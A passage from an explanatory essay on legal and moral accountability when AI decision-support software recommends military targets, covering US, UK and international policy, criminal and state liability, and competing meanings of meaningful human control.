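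On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to issue it and required a review every year afterwards. The memorandum also calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Secretary Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents resulting from decision-support systems' recommendations. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions needed an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. By early December, there was still no reliable report that the Pentagon had issued the new version.

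The Pentagon has also changed its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance that all the American services share. It approved the changes in April without announcing them, Bloomberg reported on 25 June. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, reports that the central phrase anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and that the text warns against relying too much on AI output. The U.S. Air Force has added updates from the joint publication to its own targeting doctrine, according to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026). The public can read only the 2018 edition of the joint text.

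The quoted phrase doesn't establish Wondrasek's conclusion that the new doctrine ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. The "action" could be sending a drone to look at the truck or firing a missile at it. Targeting doctrine covers the whole targeting cycle, so the new doctrine could govern decision support that the directive doesn't cover. But the public phrases don't specify who must check a recommendation, or how.

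### British policy and international talks

Britain's rulebook for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, requires "appropriate human oversight". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, cites this requirement alongside a broader British commitment to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The rulebook applies to the Ministry of Defence's AI generally, so it also covers software that only ranks targets. It doesn't define oversight of such software, which could mean reading every file or checking the error rate once a month.

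International rules are at least two years away. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted negotiators to finish it within a year. Russia objected, and because the parties decide by consensus, they settled on 21 November for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations.

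JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a mandate to American as well as Russian opposition. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028, and any party can block the result again. Even a strong treaty would probably not cover most targeting software, because the talks concern weapons, and a program that only recommends targets to an officer isn't a weapon.

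That month, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites the Chinese account, according to which AI should be "always under human control".

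Neither statement mentions decision-support systems, but Bessent's wording would cover them, since an officer who approves a recommended strike is making a military decision with AI. The wording would also be very easy to satisfy, because an officer who presses "approve" after 20 seconds is "involved". It comes from a spoken summary of a private conversation, which provides no way to check even that the officer was involved.

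### Anthropic's limits on Claude

Suppliers can also try to require a human role through their terms. Anthropic refused in 2026 to lift its ban on using Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon has a serious argument for its position. Elected leaders and their commanders, not companies, answer for the use of force. A supplier also can't see the operation, and if it could switch off its software during a battle, it could overrule people whose lives depended on the software. But the developer probably knows better than any buyer where its model fails. It can reasonably decline to sell the model for a job the model can't do safely, and the Pentagon can buy from somebody else.

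A commander can plan around limits on a tool's use that both sides agreed to in the contract, but a tool that a company shuts off remotely during a mission may get people killed. NSPM-11 treats agreed limits and remote shutdowns much alike. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of" a system that American forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. With limited exceptions, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. In *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, the think tank cep expects similar conflicts elsewhere because it thinks the cause is structural.

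However, the argument was about a narrow part of targeting, because Anthropic's ban, like the directive, concerned weapons that act on their own. It didn't stop the Pentagon from using Claude to suggest targets in Iran, as The Decoder reported. Even if the Pentagon had fully accepted the ban, an officer approving suggested targets would have had no more time or information than before.

### The officer who approved the wrong truck

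Suppose the software labels a farmer's truck a launcher, with a score of 94%. An officer spends 20 seconds on the file and approves the attack, and the bomb kills the farmer. The officer never opened a second image in the file, which plainly showed that the "launcher" was a load of pipes.

In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) examines how a court could handle such a case. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, generally requires both intent and knowledge. To convict the officer of intentionally attacking civilians, it would need proof that the officer knew the facts that made the farmer a civilian and meant to attack him. The charge would fail because the officer thought the truck was a launcher.

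The officer's mistake has to be honest but doesn't have to be reasonable, although a very unreasonable mistake may make the court doubt the officer's honesty. The content of the mistake matters more. If the officer had mistaken this farmer for a different farmer, the officer would still have intended to attack a civilian.

The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed counting "wilful blindness" as knowledge. This would apply if the officer strongly suspected what the second image showed and left it closed so that they could deny knowing. Coco, who discusses the proposal, thinks intent to attack civilians could still be missing, and the court has not adopted the proposal in any judgment.

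The war crime of causing excessive civilian harm is no easier to prove. Suppose the truck had been a real launcher, but the bomb also killed a family in the farmhouse. The court's rules require the accused to have personally judged that the harm would be clearly excessive. An officer who left that question to the software made no such judgement, which means that officers become harder to convict the less they consider the harm to civilians.

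Some courts do not require intent. Additional Protocol I makes wilful attacks on civilians a grave breach, and the Red Cross commentary defines "wilful" to include recklessness, which means accepting that a result may happen without being certain it will. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed that definition. Coco thinks the definition could cover an operator who foresaw that the machine might be wrong and had reason to be more careful, but not one who had no reason to doubt the machine.

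A confidence score on the screen makes the recklessness standard harder to apply. An officer who reads "94%" has been told that there is a 6% chance of error. If accepting any known chance of error were reckless, hardly anyone could approve a strike. A court would have to decide how much risk was too much, a threshold that lawyers have been reluctant to put into numbers.

A person is negligent if they take an unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person in their position would have noticed and avoided, even if they were unaware of it. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal laws, also requires the lapse to be a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. The table applies the three standards to four versions of the officer's conduct.

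| What the officer did | Intent | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a farm truck and approved the attack anyway | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Saw the pipes, thought the label might be wrong, and approved | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| Trusted the software and never opened the second image | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
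| Checked everything available and found no sign of an error | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

In the experiments, people showing automation bias usually behave like the officer who never opened the image, and only negligence is likely to cover that officer's conduct. The International Criminal Court has no general offence of negligently attacking civilians, though a country could create one. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider negligence or even strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind, perhaps with lighter sentences than for intentional crimes. The legal scholar Jens Ohlin has proposed an offence of recklessly committing an international crime, which would not cover this officer.

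The threat of prosecution might make officers more careful. Coco cites experiments in which people who expected to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias, but notes that other researchers dispute the finding. The threat might also make officers reject more real launchers as targets. Strict liability is hard to defend because it would punish even an officer who checked everything.

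If the drone attacks unless the officer stops it, a prosecutor has an additional problem, because the court would first have to accept that failing to press a veto button counts as "directing" an attack.

Military discipline often deals with cases that criminal courts can't. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which its crew had mistaken for a building held by the Taliban, and killed at least 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, arguing that the attack wasn't a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. American military law does punish negligent dereliction of duty, so the officer in the example could face a court-martial for failing to check the file. That offence concerns the officer's duty to the service, and a conviction wouldn't mean that anyone had committed a crime against the farmer.

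### The commander, the developer and the state

A commander who orders an attack on someone they know to be a civilian is criminally liable for the order. *Command responsibility* covers commanders who gave no such order. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a commander is liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes.

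Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. Its "should have known" standard is close to negligence, which seems to suit a headquarters where officers approve targets without reading the files, but if an officer lacked intent, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The software can't take the officer's place, because on the usual view a subordinate has to be a human being. Coco describes a proposal by the lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, which courts haven't adopted, to count any forbidden act as a crime for this purpose, whether or not a guilty person committed it.

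A prosecutor might have a stronger case based on what the commander personally decided. The statute treats a result as intended if the person knows it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the earlier example of 900 strikes at 95%, the commander can expect about 45 to go wrong, and where farmers share the roads with launchers, some of the dead will almost certainly be civilians. The commander knows this even without knowing which strikes will kill them.

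The defence would argue that each of those attacks was aimed at a launcher, and that commanders in every war have known some attacks would go wrong. That argument is probably enough when 95% of identifications are correct. It is less convincing when a commander lowers a threshold to add names to a list, knowing that a quarter of the people added aren't militants. No court appears to have tested the argument.

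Software developers are harder to hold criminally responsible. A programmer who deliberately codes unlawful targets into a weapon could be guilty of a war crime. But a company that ships software it knows confuses pipes with launch tubes doesn't intend to kill farmers, much as Patriot's developers didn't intend to kill aircrew when they left a known misclassification unfixed. In its statement to NOTUS, the Pentagon places responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software", and does not mention the software's developers.

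Civil courts offer little more, at least in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many lawsuits over faulty designs. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of. The duty to warn is useful because it gives a developer a reason to disclose that its software misidentifies pipes as launch tubes. The other two conditions fit such software less well, because a model that its developer retrains every few weeks may no longer match any specification the government approved.

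A state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do in that capacity, including their mistakes and acts against orders. This responsibility doesn't depend on finding an officer guilty, and the state can't avoid it by blaming an algorithm. The United Nations mission that investigated the Minab school strike made its finding on verification against the United States without having to convict anyone.

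The state is still responsible only if it broke a rule, and it hasn't breached the duty to verify if its staff did everything feasible. In the example, the picture that would have saved the farmer was already in the file, and staff could have opened it in seconds. A government would struggle to argue that this wasn't feasible. Blaming the pace of 80 recommendations an hour probably wouldn't help, because the government set that pace.

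State responsibility can cover bad software, bad orders and too few staff all at once, which no criminal trial of one officer can do. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, and the two governments settled in 1996, nearly eight years after the plane was shot down. The United States agreed to pay the victims' families 61.8 million dollars without admitting legal liability. But the money for such payments comes from taxpayers, and the people who made the decisions about software, orders and staffing may never have to explain them.

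### Responsibility gaps and misplaced blame

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be blamed for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons. He holds that a war is fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon chooses to attack a farmer. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose badly, and the more autonomous it is, the less they or the commander who launched it can predict or control what it does. The machine can't be responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, and compares them with child soldiers, who can also kill without being fully responsible for it.

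The best reply is that releasing an unpredictable weapon is itself a choice. A commander who can't tell what a drone will attack has a strong reason not to launch it over farmland, and deserves more blame, not less, for launching it. This reply doesn't cover deaths that occur after careful testing and careful orders. For those, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), the crucial question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is to blame. A bomb with a broken fin can also kill a farmer through nobody's fault. People accept this, up to a point, if the makers kept the risk reasonably low and the people exposed to it aren't endangered simply to keep somebody else safe.

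Sparrow's gap also differs from the one in criminal law because it arises where nobody is at fault. The officer who never opened the second image did something wrong, even though the International Criminal Court couldn't convict them. A new offence could cover that officer's conduct, but it wouldn't close Sparrow's gap.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

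In the truck example, an inquiry might well examine only the officer's 20 seconds. Its findings would be accurate, but they would leave out the commander who demanded 80 decisions an hour and the designer who put the second image behind an extra click.

But operators do sometimes make errors they could have avoided. An officer who had three quiet minutes and spent them on the phone shouldn't be able to blame the screen design. Blaming every error on "the system" also gives officers less reason to look. And military inquiries don't always treat the operator as Elish would predict. American investigators found that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had followed the rules, and the Navy punished nobody aboard the Vincennes. The greater danger in those cases was that nobody took the blame, rather than that the wrong person did. Elish's argument is most useful when it leads investigators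 to ask what an officer could have done differently with the time, training and information they had.

Other researchers doubt that it makes sense to look for one decision-maker. They describe agency as *distributed*, meaning that people and machines produce the decision together. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* describes part of how this happens. When an algorithm flags a person's routine as suspicious or a building as a possible target, it shapes the decision as well as informing it, and its statistical authority can discourage people from questioning the result. The farmer might be alive if any one of four steps had been missing: the labelling of launcher pictures years ago, an engineer's choice of threshold, the rule that ranked the truck first, or the officer's agreement.

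The claim that everyone involved contributed to an error is hard to dispute as a description, but it creates a practical problem for courts, which need to name who is responsible. Each person can point to the others, and the machine, which contributed a great deal, can't be questioned under oath or punished.

Several people can each be fully responsible for the same death, just as two people who rob a bank together are each guilty of the whole robbery. Even when many people influenced a decision, an investigator can ask whether each of them could have prevented the death and whether they should have known to. Answering those questions requires the software's logs, because without them the officer's click may be the only human act that anyone can prove.

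### Two meanings of "meaningful human control"

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Defense Department should exercise meaningful human control of AI, and many governments and campaigners want a treaty to require such control. "Meaningful human control" can mean that a person approves each attack, or that people use their judgement earlier, through design, testing and orders.

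When a person must approve each attack, someone considers the specific target at that time and may know of a reason to spare it. This approach is also easier for the public to understand and for a court to examine. But the approval can be meaningless, for example if the review takes only 20 seconds, the list presented hides the alternatives, or all the evidence in the file comes from one old record.

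Some of these weaknesses have remedies. Wondrasek lists three from the writer Eli Talbert: the analyst who finds a target shouldn't be the commander who authorises the attack, the software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, and the analyst should write one sentence explaining the decision. Coco similarly suggests that operators give a full explanation whenever they accept a machine's choice or decline to veto it. If the extra steps took two minutes per target, 80 targets an hour would add 160 minutes of work, or about three more people, which is a small increase in staff. Someone would also have to read the explanations, because an officer could paste "matches launcher profile" for every target without explaining any of the decisions.

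The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues for earlier judgement. It says operators should monitor the system's overall performance rather than serve as a last-minute check on individual targets. They should look for odd outputs or a drift away from the expected pattern of attacks, and step in when something is going wrong systematically. The institute considers this more realistic than asking people to second-guess single decisions under fire.

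Monitoring a system's error rate is surely adequate for incoming missiles, but with trucks, people may die before a supervisor has reason to step in. Suppose tests found that 2% of a system's attacks would hit the wrong vehicle, but a new type of farm trailer has raised the rate to 10%. A supervisor stops the system if at least 3 of its last 50 attacks were wrong. Over 50 attacks, this rule would catch the change about 89% of the time, and would stop a system still at 2% about 8% of the time. Those are good statistical results, but the supervisor can't act until the system has hit three wrong vehicles, each of which may have had a farmer in it.

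The supervisor would also need to know promptly which attacks were wrong. Monitoring works in a factory because an inspector can measure a faulty part. After a missile strike, however, it can take weeks to learn whether the attack was wrong, and sometimes nobody ever finds out.

Individual approval can stop an attack on this truck, but earlier choices about design and orders determine how many farm trucks the system sends to the officer. When a drone can circle for another minute at little risk, a force has no good reason to give up either safeguard. Britain's phrase "context-appropriate" involvement allows a force to use both, but also to drop individual approval whenever it becomes inconvenient. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of this kind of drift, in which the standard of civilian protection falls because militaries gradually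 accept less human judgement. It calls on states to write into their doctrine how they will maintain the standard when they use AI.

The choice between the two meanings also affects who can answer for a mistake. If someone approves each attack, there is an obvious person to question, but it may be the wrong one. If the force relies on earlier judgement, engineers, testers and commanders make the important choices, sometimes years before the war, and it is hard to hold any of them criminally responsible. Such a force should therefore require a named officer to sign for each threshold, target profile and software update, with the test results attached. Investigators looking into the farmer's death could then question the person who set the threshold as well as the one who had 20 seconds to read the file.
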